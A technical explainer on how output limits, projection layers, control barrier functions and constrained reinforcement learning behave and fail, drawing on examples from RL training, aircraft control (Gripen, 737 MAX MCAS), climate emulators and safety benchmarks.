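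To find which updates make training collapse, the researchers trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Methods with no limit on policy change collapsed. Training became stable when the researchers blocked only updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates.

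This is good evidence that some limit is necessary, but weaker evidence against PPO's. When a token's probability falls by 0.5, the ratio is always 0.5 or below, so PPO's clip would trip on those updates too. The stronger evidence against limiting the ratio is that the clip also trips unnecessarily. When Qi and colleagues removed it for tokens with a probability below 0.1, the model learned considerably faster. Their replacement limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. In five larger experiments, models trained with it remained stable and learned faster than the clipped baselines, which were often unstable.

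### Value estimates that train on themselves

Many agents choose actions by estimating their value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. A reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times its size, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. After a reward r and a new situation s′, the network trains towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target contains the network's own estimate, and taking the maximum favours whichever action the network overestimates most. An agent that can act will try that action, receive less reward than estimated and correct the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment histories, so it can't correct its estimates by trying actions.

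In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents side by side to control a simulated hopping robot. Both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. When they trained an agent on an expert's records instead, it soon preferred actions the expert had never taken, and its value estimates diverged.

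*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the loop gain with an example of two situations. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The model has one weight, w, and estimates the first situation's value at w and the second's, which follows it, at 2w. If training updates w only from the first situation and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the target for the first estimate is 1.98w. Moving the estimate a tenth of the way to that target multiplies w by 1.098. Starting from 1, w passes a million after 148 updates.

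*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same process in full neural networks and calls it self-excitation. Training on a recorded action also shifts the estimate for the unseen action that supplies the target. If the target rises faster than the estimate being trained to match it, the gap widens. In a two-layer ReLU network, a change in the prediction at the point (0.1, 0.2) caused a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). Such networks extrapolate in straight lines, so a small change of slope near the data becomes a large change in the prediction far away. Using steps 450 to 500 of one run, Yue and colleagues correctly predicted a collapse at step 605.

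### A ceiling for the estimates

Some estimates are impossible whatever the agent does. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, no value can exceed the sum

$$S = R_{\max} + \gamma R_{\max} + \gamma^2 R_{\max} + \dots$$

Everything after the first term is γS, so S = R_max + γS, which gives

$$S = \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

For R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the ceiling is 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this figure to detect divergence in variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. With plain Q-learning, estimates exceeded it in 61% of runs. They often passed a million and then fell back below 100, and none became infinite. Those agents were still collecting new data that could correct their estimates, which an offline agent cannot do.

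Clipping the next situation's value inside the target stops the growth. In the two-situation example, the target can't exceed 0.99 × 100, so w settles at 99, although the true value is zero. As with the booksellers' $200 cap, the loop settles near the worst value the limit allows.

Clipping value estimates protects against numerical collapse. *Efficient Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with a High Replay Ratio and Regularization* (2023) used a clip to suppress divergence in tasks where each step earns −1 or 0, so values must lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 0. Computing targets from an older copy of the network is a common alternative, but it is not enough by itself. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) gives an example that diverges with such a copy whenever γ is above 5/6, and overcomes the divergence by adding a clip.

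A tighter ceiling catches more overestimates. *B3C* (2025), a method for training several agents offline, clips targets at the highest total reward of any episode in the data. If the best recorded episode earned 20, an estimate of 90 for an unseen action can't push a target above 20. But an agent that combines the best parts of several episodes might truly earn more than 20, so *B3C* allows a multiple of the maximum.

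The agent may still choose badly with either ceiling. Suppose a well-documented action has an accurate estimate of 60 and three unseen actions have estimates clipped to 100. The agent will prefer the unseen actions, and it can no longer rank those three against each other.

Layer normalisation instead acts on the gain, by rescaling the signals inside a layer to a fixed average and spread. Distant inputs then no longer produce enormous signals, and training on recorded actions has much less effect on the estimates for those inputs. Yue and colleagues tested it on nine simulated movement tasks with only 1% of the usual data. Every standard method diverged, including those designed to keep estimates for unseen actions low. Adding layer normalisation raised the total score of one such method, conservative Q-learning, from 50 to 300, and raised another's from 70 to 228. It made little difference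 with the full data.

For an offline agent, layer normalisation therefore seems the better first choice, because it can improve the estimates, while a clip mostly contains them. The weights of the final layer can still grow, however, so layer normalisation sets no fixed ceiling, and a clip at R_max/(1 − γ) is an easy addition. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also targets the gain, by rescaling the value updates by the spread of values in each batch. This stopped the growth without changing the solution that training aims for. Penalties on unseen actions can also cause runaway estimates. *RankQ* (2026) points out that the penalty in conservative Q-learning has no lower bound, so long training can drive estimates far too low.

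### Error that builds up behind a limit

Limiting a controller's output can cause a problem that engineers call integrator windup. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors, so that even a small error eventually produces a correction. If the output is already at its limit, the total keeps growing with no effect, and the controller can't respond properly again until the excess has been removed from the total.

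A heater has a maximum output of 5 kilowatts and a target of 20°C. Every hour, the controller adds to a running total half the gap in degrees between the target and the room's temperature, and sets the heater to that many kilowatts. It is 14°C outside and each kilowatt warms the closed room by 2°C, so 3 kilowatts hold it at 20°C. Then somebody leaves a door open for eight hours, and the room stays at 14°C whatever the heater does.

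| Moment | Total | Heater (kW) | Total, with anti-windup | Heater (kW), with anti-windup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the door opens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After 1 hour open | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After 8 hours open | 27 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 hour after closing | 25 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 hours after closing | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 hours after closing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With the heater at full power, the closed room reaches 24°C, which reduces the total by only 2 each hour, so the room stays too hot for 12 hours. The anti-windup fix clips the total as well as the output, which cuts the overheating to one hour. Another version stops adding to the total while the heater is at its limit. Both require the controller to have information about the limit, which may be missing if somebody adds the clip later as a separate safety device.

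### Limits on speed

A rate limiter bounds how fast an output can change, which can add a dangerous delay in a feedback loop. Suppose a pilot's command to a control surface moves back and forth between 20° up and 20° down once a second, at a steady 80° per second, but the limiter lets the surface move at only 40° per second. When the command reaches 20° up and turns back, the surface is still rising. The surface reverses only when the command has fallen to the surface's position, 10° up, an eighth of a second after the command reversed.

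Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, give 45°, or an eighth of a cycle, as the typical phase margin of an unstable fighter such as the company's JAS 39 Gripen. The phase margin is roughly the extra lag a control loop can have before its corrections begin to sustain an oscillation. They explain that designers put limiters in the software to keep the hydraulics from reaching their own speed limit, and that a saturated limiter uses up much of this margin.

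Saab lost two Gripens in this way. Aeroseum's *The Gripen* recounts that the first prototype began to swing violently from side to side while landing from its sixth flight on 2 February 1989. On 8 August 1993 the same pilot was flying a production aircraft at a Stockholm festival. According to *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) by SHK, the Swedish accident board, the pilot pushed the stick fully to the right to leave a slow turn and then reversed it, but the aircraft rolled about 20° past level. After two more swings it pitched up into a stall, and the pilot ejected. The board traced both crashes to flaws in the control system.

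FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that extreme stick movements could saturate the Gripen's computers, and that this and the limited speed of the control surfaces delayed the aircraft's response. Saab's revised software removed the delay with 11 filters that restrained the stick commands as the surfaces neared top speed. Gentle test flying would not reveal such a fault, because the speed limit has no effect until the commands are fast. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) describes the onset of the oscillations that such delays can cause as "cliff-like".

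### Limits on each activation

The Boeing 737 MAX limited each movement of its stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface that sets the aircraft's balance, but not the total movement. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5° per activation, at 0.27° per second, so a full activation took about nine seconds.

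If the pilots countered MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, releasing a switch reset it. Five seconds later, it could move the stabiliser again by a fixed amount, regardless of the stabiliser's current position. With the sensor stuck at a false high reading, this cycle could repeat indefinitely. Two full activations without enough correction between them add up to 5°, and eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. On the flight before the first crash, another crew had met the same fault and switched off the stabiliser motor, so survival had depended on the pilots diagnosing the problem.

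Boeing had not tested this sequence. According to AirInsight, Indonesia's investigators of the first crash found that the simulator tests for the hazard assessment never let MCAS reach the full 2.5°. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" instead of "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and so did not examine repeated ones. A Seattle Times story, reposted in the pilots' forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, says Boeing had raised the limit from 0.6° to 2.5° after the original design.

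According to the FAA, the redesigned software compares two sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. MCAS can activate only once in each episode of high angle of attack, and the trim switches no longer reset it. Its downward commands in one episode can't exceed 2.5° in total, even if the pilots interrupt them. The software also disables MCAS once the stabiliser passes a reference position, regardless of how many separate commands moved it there. This leaves the pilots enough movement in the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, to control the nose with the column alone.

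## Constraint layers that project outputs onto a permitted set

Clipping treats each number separately, but many limits apply to several numbers together, such as a budget divided between two kinds of advertising. A constraint layer handles these limits jointly, by moving the model's proposal to the nearest permitted output. If y_raw is the proposal and C the permitted set, the layer computes

$$y = \arg\min_{z \in C} \lVert z - y_{\text{raw}} \rVert^2$$

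Mathematicians call this a projection. Clipping is the special case in which C is a range for a single number.

### One limit on two numbers

Suppose the shop splits its advertising between web search and posters and may spend at most $10,000 a week in total. Its model proposes $9,000 and $5,000, which is $4,000 too much. In thousands of dollars, the limit is g·y ≤ b with g = (1, 1) and b = 10, and the nearest permitted point is

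$$y = y_{\text{raw}} - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g \cdot y_{\text{raw}} - b}{g \cdot g}\right) g$$

The fraction is (14 − 10)/2 = 2, so the layer subtracts $2,000 from each amount and returns $7,000 and $3,000. A proposal within the limit passes through unchanged.

With several limits, this formula may not be enough. For a proposal of 13 and 1 it gives 11 and −1, but spending on posters can't be negative. Clipping the −1 to 0 raises the total to 11, which breaks the first limit again. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is 10 and 0. With hundreds of limits, finding that point usually takes an iterative algorithm.

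The nearest permitted budget may not be the most profitable one. The layer takes $2,000 from each kind of advertising even if search brings in far more orders per dollar. Like clipping, it also discards information. It turns a proposal of $12,000 and $8,000 into $7,000 and $3,000, the same output it gives for $9,000 and $5,000, so training that uses only the layer's output can't distinguish the two proposals.

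The main alternative is a penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows with the violation. If training minimises half the squared distance from the proposal (9, 5) plus λ/2 times the squared overspend, the remaining overspend is 4/(1 + 2λ) thousand dollars. That is $1,333 for λ = 1 and $98 for λ = 20, and it never reaches zero. In a novel situation the overspend could be much larger, because the penalty acts only during training.

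*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) compared penalties with a projection layer on a toy problem in which a network steered a point towards a target outside the square the point had to stay in. With a small penalty, the network broke the limits. With a large one, it kept to them but steered less well. A network with a projection layer met the limits to within 0.001 in all 1,000 test cases, with an objective value about 0.02% above the optimum.

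### From safety layers to fast projections

OptNet, introduced in 2017, put an optimisation problem inside a neural network as a layer. The layer solves the problem again for every input, which is flexible but slow. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, found a much cheaper method for agents that control physical systems. For each quantity with a limit, such as the distance to a wall, they trained a small network to predict how the agent's action a would change it in situation s:

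$$\text{next value} \approx \text{current value} + g(s) \cdot a$$

Because this is linear in the action, the one-line formula above gives the correction. The researchers trained these networks on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then trained agents to steer a simulated ball or spaceship without touching the boundaries. The agents with the safety layer never violated a limit in any of the ten runs of each of the four tasks. When the researchers instead penalised agents for approaching a boundary, many episodes ended in violations, whatever margin they chose.

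The tasks suited the method, since the walls did not move and the formula assumes that a permitted action exists and that only one limit matters at a time. The layer also had a buffer, because it began correcting the ball 0.1 units from the edge of a region one unit wide.

A more general weakness is that the constraint is learned, so the layer guarantees only that the small network predicts an action to be safe. Dalal and colleagues found that when they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions were more accurate than with a new random action at every step, but the layer protected the agent less well. Developers therefore need to test the layer with an agent that pushes against the limits, as well as testing the network's predictions on held-out data.

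Later work addressed problems with many simultaneous limits. DC3, from 2021, computes some of the outputs from the others so that all equations hold, then reduces any remaining violations in a fixed number of steps. Pinet splits the limits into two sets that are each easy to project onto, then alternates between them until the result very nearly satisfies both. Grontas and colleagues tested these methods on problems with 1,000 variables, 500 equations and 500 inequalities. They counted an answer as good if it violated no limit by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of a conventional solver's.

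| Method | Time for one problem | Time for 1,024 problems | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC3 | 0.0016 s | 0.025 s | Violations too large for practical use |
| Pinet | 0.0063 s | 0.28 s | The vast majority good |
| JAXopt, a general solver used as a layer | 0.058 s | 19 s | Better than DC3, worse than Pinet |
| Conventional solver | 10 s | About 3 hours | The standard for comparison |

Pinet's advantage over a conventional solver depends on the problem. On single problems with 100 variables and a simple bowl-shaped objective function, the solver took 0.0019 seconds and Pinet took 0.0055, so there is little reason to use a network unless many problems need to be solved at once.

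Pinet also requires a convex permitted set, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside the set. This excludes a rule such as "stay out of this circle", because a line between two points outside a circle can cross it. *HardNet++* (2026) handles curved limits by projecting repeatedly. Its proof that the violation shrinks towards zero depends on assumptions about how smooth the limits are.

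### The braking car

For a moving system, the permitted actions change from moment to moment. A control barrier function is a quantity h that must stay at or above zero, and the layer allows only actions that keep it there. For a car at distance D from a stationary obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking a, a suitable choice is

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The second term is the stopping distance, which is 400/10 = 40 metres at 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s². The simplest layer does nothing until h reaches zero and then brakes fully, which stops the car at the obstacle.

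The usual version intervenes more gradually, by requiring that h never falls faster than γh, where γ is a constant. If u is the car's acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v − vu/a, so the requirement becomes

$$u \le -a + \frac{a\,\gamma\,h}{v}$$

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the car may not accelerate when it is 60 metres from the obstacle. It must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 metres and at the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. The layer applies the permitted acceleration nearest to the one requested, so in effect it clips the request at a limit that depends on speed and distance.

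The barrier function h has to include the braking limit, or the layer can require more braking than the car can produce. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) describes a cruise controller that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. In simulation it kept the gap, but only by exceeding the usual comfort limits on acceleration. A second version included the maximum braking force in the barrier, so that every state defined as safe had an allowed action.

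That guarantee fails if the braking figure is wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s². It now needs 80 metres to stop, but the simplest layer still waits until 40, and the car hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 2.5 \times 40} \approx 14 \text{ m/s}$$

Although the gradual version starts braking sooner, the car still hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s. Assuming the worst road conditions at all times would prevent the collision, but the car would then keep 80 metres away from obstacles even on dry roads, and the layer would often trip unnecessarily.

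In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated a harsher case, in which a car travelling at 10 m/s met obstacles on a patch of black ice with a quarter of the normal friction. Its software had no information about the ice until the car reached it. Four safety filters whose fallback was braking failed in 62% to 78% of 100 trials. A filter that could also fall back on changing lanes failed in none, so having only one fallback caused much of the danger.

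A constraint layer can still help when the errors in its model are smaller. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested barriers learned at a friction of 1.0 on a vehicle with a friction of 0.70. The planner was unsafe on 7 of 16 obstacle layouts by itself and on 1 of 16 when the barrier layer corrected it. With so few layouts, some of that difference could be chance. The layer could relax its limits slightly when it had to, and it did so in 1.0% of steps, compared with 0.16% at the original friction. Unusually frequent relaxation could therefore alert an operator that the model no longer fits the road.

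Measurement errors can also cause a collision. If the sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres, the simplest layer starts braking at 35 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s even on a dry road. If the sensor reads the speed as 19 m/s when it is really 20, the car hits at about 6 m/s. A fixed buffer of 5 metres covers either error at this speed. But at 40 m/s, the same 5% error in speed requires almost 16 metres, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. The guarantees from Kim and colleagues apply only if the sensors supply correct limits.

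Sometimes no permitted action exists. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, stopping in time requires braking at 6.7 m/s², but the car can brake at only 5 m/s². The projection then has no solution, so the designer must decide beforehand what the layer does in such cases, such as minimising the violation or handing control to a backup controller.

### Conservation laws in climate models

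Climate emulators are neural networks that imitate physics-based climate simulations at around a hundred times the speed. A typical one predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses that prediction as its next input, so simulating a century takes about 146,000 steps. Small errors in the total amount of air or water can accumulate over such a run. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) says designers built exact conservation into an emulator called ACE for century-long runs.

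Its second version, ACE2, sets negative rainfall to zero, keeps the mass of dry air constant and multiplies rainfall everywhere by a single factor so that the global water budget balances:

$$\text{rain} = \text{evaporation} - \text{increase in atmospheric water}$$

This rescaling doesn't choose the nearest permitted output, but like a projection it forces every output to obey the law.

*Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with and without the corrections. Without them, the average surface pressure of dry air drifted by up to 1,332 pascals in three-day forecasts, as if more than 1% of the atmosphere had appeared or vanished. The corrections cut this drift to 0.06 pascals and the share of the globe with negative rainfall from 33% to zero. Accuracy changed much less. Errors in one-day temperature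 forecasts fell by about 1%, while rainfall errors over ten days rose by 2.5%.

A balanced budget can also hide a model that is getting worse. *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (Chapman, Schreck and Sha, 2026) describes an emulator whose raw rainfall went from 4% too low to 20% too low over 18 passes through the training data. The correction it needed grew from 2.4% to 24.1%, while the corrected budget balanced at every step. This happened because the correction discards information, in the same way that 9 and 5 became indistinguishable from 12 and 8 in the shop's budget. Doubling the raw rainfall halves the correction factor and leaves the output unchanged, so a loss computed on the output can't train the model to get the raw total right.

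Chapman and colleagues fixed this by computing the loss on the raw prediction and adding a penalty for imbalance, while still correcting the final output. The correction fell below 1% within one more pass. In a short follow-up experiment, either change alone prevented the drift. Engineers who use such a layer should therefore record how much it changes the output, because the corrected output will always appear to satisfy the constraint.

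Conservation constraints do little to correct a model's response to a climate it has not seen. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of ACE2 trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020. When the sea surface was made 4°C warmer and carbon dioxide was left unchanged, the model's air warmed only slightly over the oceans and cooled over land. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together in the training data, and the model's predicted warming depended too much on carbon dioxide. The researchers trained new versions with and without an energy-conservation constraint, and the constraint made no consistent difference to this test. Adding simulations in which carbon dioxide varied independently of sea temperature made the decisive difference, reducing the typical error in the warming pattern to 0.22°C.

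In another test, the correction itself caused an error. Clark and colleagues suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide in a version trained only on climates that had already adjusted to their carbon dioxide level. Its atmosphere should have warmed gradually, but it moved almost at once towards the final, much moister state. Predicted evaporation rose only modestly, so the correction balanced the budget by cutting global rainfall by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times the drop in the physics-based model. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) tried rescaling evaporation instead in a related model, and the response to quadrupled carbon dioxide had the wrong sign. The budget fixes only the relation between rainfall, evaporation and atmospheric water, so if the predicted increase in atmospheric water is wrong, balancing the budget shifts the error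 to rainfall or evaporation.

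## Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the limit into training so that the agent learns to stay within it, whereas a constraint layer corrects a system's outputs while the system runs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, harm affects what the agent learns only if the designer makes it part of the reward, for example as a fixed penalty for each collision.

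The right penalty for breaking a constraint is hard to guess. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot spent far too long outside the safe area, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm and reward separate. A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent's task: the possible situations and actions, the rewards, and the probabilities of what happens next. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is

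$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a designer can state such a limit directly, whereas no formula turns a safety requirement into the right penalty. They also discuss the objection that somebody still has to define the cost, so a mistake in the reward may become a mistake in the cost. They reply that developers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They conjecture that such a rule would transfer well between tasks.

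### Putting a price on cost

The usual method turns the limit into a price that changes during training. It maximises the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts the price by the amount the cost is over or under the limit, times a step size K:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

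Suppose a warehouse robot can save time by crossing an area where people walk, and x crossings per shift earn it a reward of 10x − x²/2. Without a limit, it settles at 10 crossings. The designer sets a limit of 4 crossings and K = 1. Each policy update changes x by a fifth of the Lagrangian's slope, which is 10 − x − λ. The robot starts 6 crossings over the limit, so λ rises from 0 to 6. The slope is then 10 − 10 − 6 = −6, and the crossings fall by 1.2, to 8.8.

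A multiplier of 6 is exactly right, because a robot penalized 6 per crossing would eventually settle at 4 crossings. But the robot is still making 8.8 crossings, which is too many, so the multiplier continues to rise.

| Updates | Multiplier | Crossings | Multiplier, with proportional term | Crossings, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 18.0 | 6.4 |
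| 2 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 13 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The multiplier overshoots because it is a running total of past violations, like the total in the heater's controller. It can fall only while crossings are below the limit, so the robot becomes far too cautious. The multiplier then falls too low, and crossings exceed the limit again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports such oscillation or slow overshoot in most of the simulated tasks tried. The paper also notes that proofs of the method's convergence assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the multiplier takes full effect.

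In their experiments, increasing K shortened the oscillations and eventually removed them. But when K was high, the multiplier swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds two terms to the running total. The proportional term depends on the current excess and disappears as soon as the excess does. The last two columns of the table use this term with a weight of 2, and their crossings never fall below 3.3. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit.

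The weights of these terms need tuning. If a designer makes every reward ten times larger, the right multiplier is also ten times larger, so the old weights respond too weakly. Stooke and colleagues correct this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. The choice of optimiser can also matter. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adjusts the multiplier with Adam, which rescales gradients, so the first adjustment is the same size whether the cost exceeds its limit by 1 or by 100.

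Researchers are still looking for steadier multipliers. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports less oscillation with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty for violations. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a limit equal to the agent's current cost and lower it smoothly to d, while estimating and cancelling disturbances. They report up to 74% fewer violations than with earlier multiplier methods, although the gradual limit permits some violations early in training by design.

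### Calculating the multiplier afresh

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, has no running total. At each update it looks for the policy that earns the most reward among those close to the current one whose predicted cost is within the limit, and it calculates the multiplier from scratch. If no nearby policy qualifies, the update simply reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

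$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ is the largest permitted KL divergence between the old and new policies, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any situation.

This guarantee can be too weak to rule anything out. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the last term is about 140, but if no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 anyway. The evidence for CPO therefore comes from experiments. In the original experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit, while an ordinary multiplier often overcorrected or undercorrected.

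### Results on common benchmarks

Harder tests reversed that ranking. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a shared set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 of them, with three runs per task and a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They compared these agents with ones trained without a limit using PPO, a newer relative of TRPO.

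| Method | Final reward, relative to PPO | Final excess over the limit, relative to PPO | Cost over all of training, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The multiplier methods ended near the limit but gave up most of the reward. With a four-legged robot, they earned 0% and 5% of PPO's reward. CPO earned much more, but mainly by breaking the limit. Ray and colleagues attribute these violations to errors in CPO's approximations. They had also left out a learned predictor of unsafe states that the original CPO used as a safety margin.

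The last column matters for any robot that learns outside a simulator. Even the methods that finished close to the limit had accumulated a quarter of the unconstrained agent's costs during training. Ray and colleagues see this as a basic limitation of agents that learn only from their latest experience, because such agents must keep having accidents to learn about them.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor suite, compared eight constrained algorithms. On six tasks with a speed limit, PPO with a multiplier cut violations by 98% and reward by 45%. Navigation among randomly placed hazards was harder. On 20 such tasks, PPO with an ordinary multiplier ended training within the constraint limit on 14, PPO with a PID multiplier on 9 and CPO on 8. Their average rewards were 36%, 30% and 67% of unconstrained PPO's. During training, however, the PID version spent less time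 far above the limit than the ordinary one, so smoother training evidently doesn't ensure that the final policy complies.

These methods have done no better in newer comparisons. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) used six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with limits of 5 or 10, running each algorithm three times. CPO broke the limit during training on every task, and so did an ordinary multiplier combined with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience.

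*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reports the probability of staying safe at the end of training on ten control tasks. CPO scored 100% on two tasks and between 90% and 99.5% on the rest. PPO with a multiplier scored 100% on one task and 0% on four. Agents with a shield scored 100% on all ten, but they had the advantage of a ready-made safe controller.

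### What an average permits

Part of the trouble is that the constraint limits only the average cost. A policy that incurs no cost in 99 runs and a cost of 100 in one run averages 1, so it satisfies a limit of 1 just as well as a policy that incurs a cost of 1 every time.

| Measure | 99 runs at 0, one at 100 | Every run at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Share of runs costing 50 or more | 1% | 0% |
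| Average of the worst 5% of runs | 20 | 1 |
| Worst run | 100 | 1 |

Each of the lower rows can serve as a stricter constraint. A chance constraint limits the share of runs whose cost exceeds a threshold, but not how far they exceed it. A tail-risk constraint, also called a conditional value at risk constraint, limits the average cost of the worst runs. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability one.

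*Saute RL* (2022) shows how much the choice matters. Its method adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observations and changes the objective according to that budget. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the safety costs during training were as follows.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
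| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Tail-risk constraint | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Almost-sure constraint | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier lowered the average cost but had a worse 99th percentile than no constraint. The almost-sure method still had an average cost of 0.22 per episode. At most 1% of its episodes had any cost, so those episodes must have averaged at least 22.

Strictness made little difference to performance on this task, where all the methods scored between 2.72 and 2.96. It can reduce performance much more on other tasks. In tests by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a version of PPO with *Saute RL* was consistently safe and earned the highest reward on a hopping task, but it earned only a tiny reward on two tasks with hazards around the goal.

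They also give a simple example of how strict limits can reduce reward. With an average limit of 0.5, the best policy chooses a risky action half the time and earns an average reward of 0.5. A constraint that has to hold in every run forbids the risky action. Whether the stricter constraint is worth the lost reward depends on the harm. An average is a sensible measure for wear on a robot's joints, but for injuries to people the worst runs matter most.

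Ji and colleagues cite studies in which constrained training made language models less toxic. One of these methods, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then uses a multiplier to balance the two scores. A limit on average harm can still allow a very harmful answer to a rare question if most answers are harmless.

### When conditions change

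A policy that meets its limit in training may break it elsewhere, because the expected cost is an average over the training situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the warehouse robot has a limit of 4 near misses per shift. In training, 90% of shifts are quiet and have none, and the crowded 10% have 40 each, so the average is exactly 4. In a warehouse where half the shifts are crowded, the same policy averages 20. The robot also handled crowds badly in training, but they were too rare for the limit to correct this.

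Changes in dynamics, such as a heavier load or a slippery floor, can make a safe action unsafe. Even subtle changes may produce near misses because the policy was not trained to adjust its actions to them.

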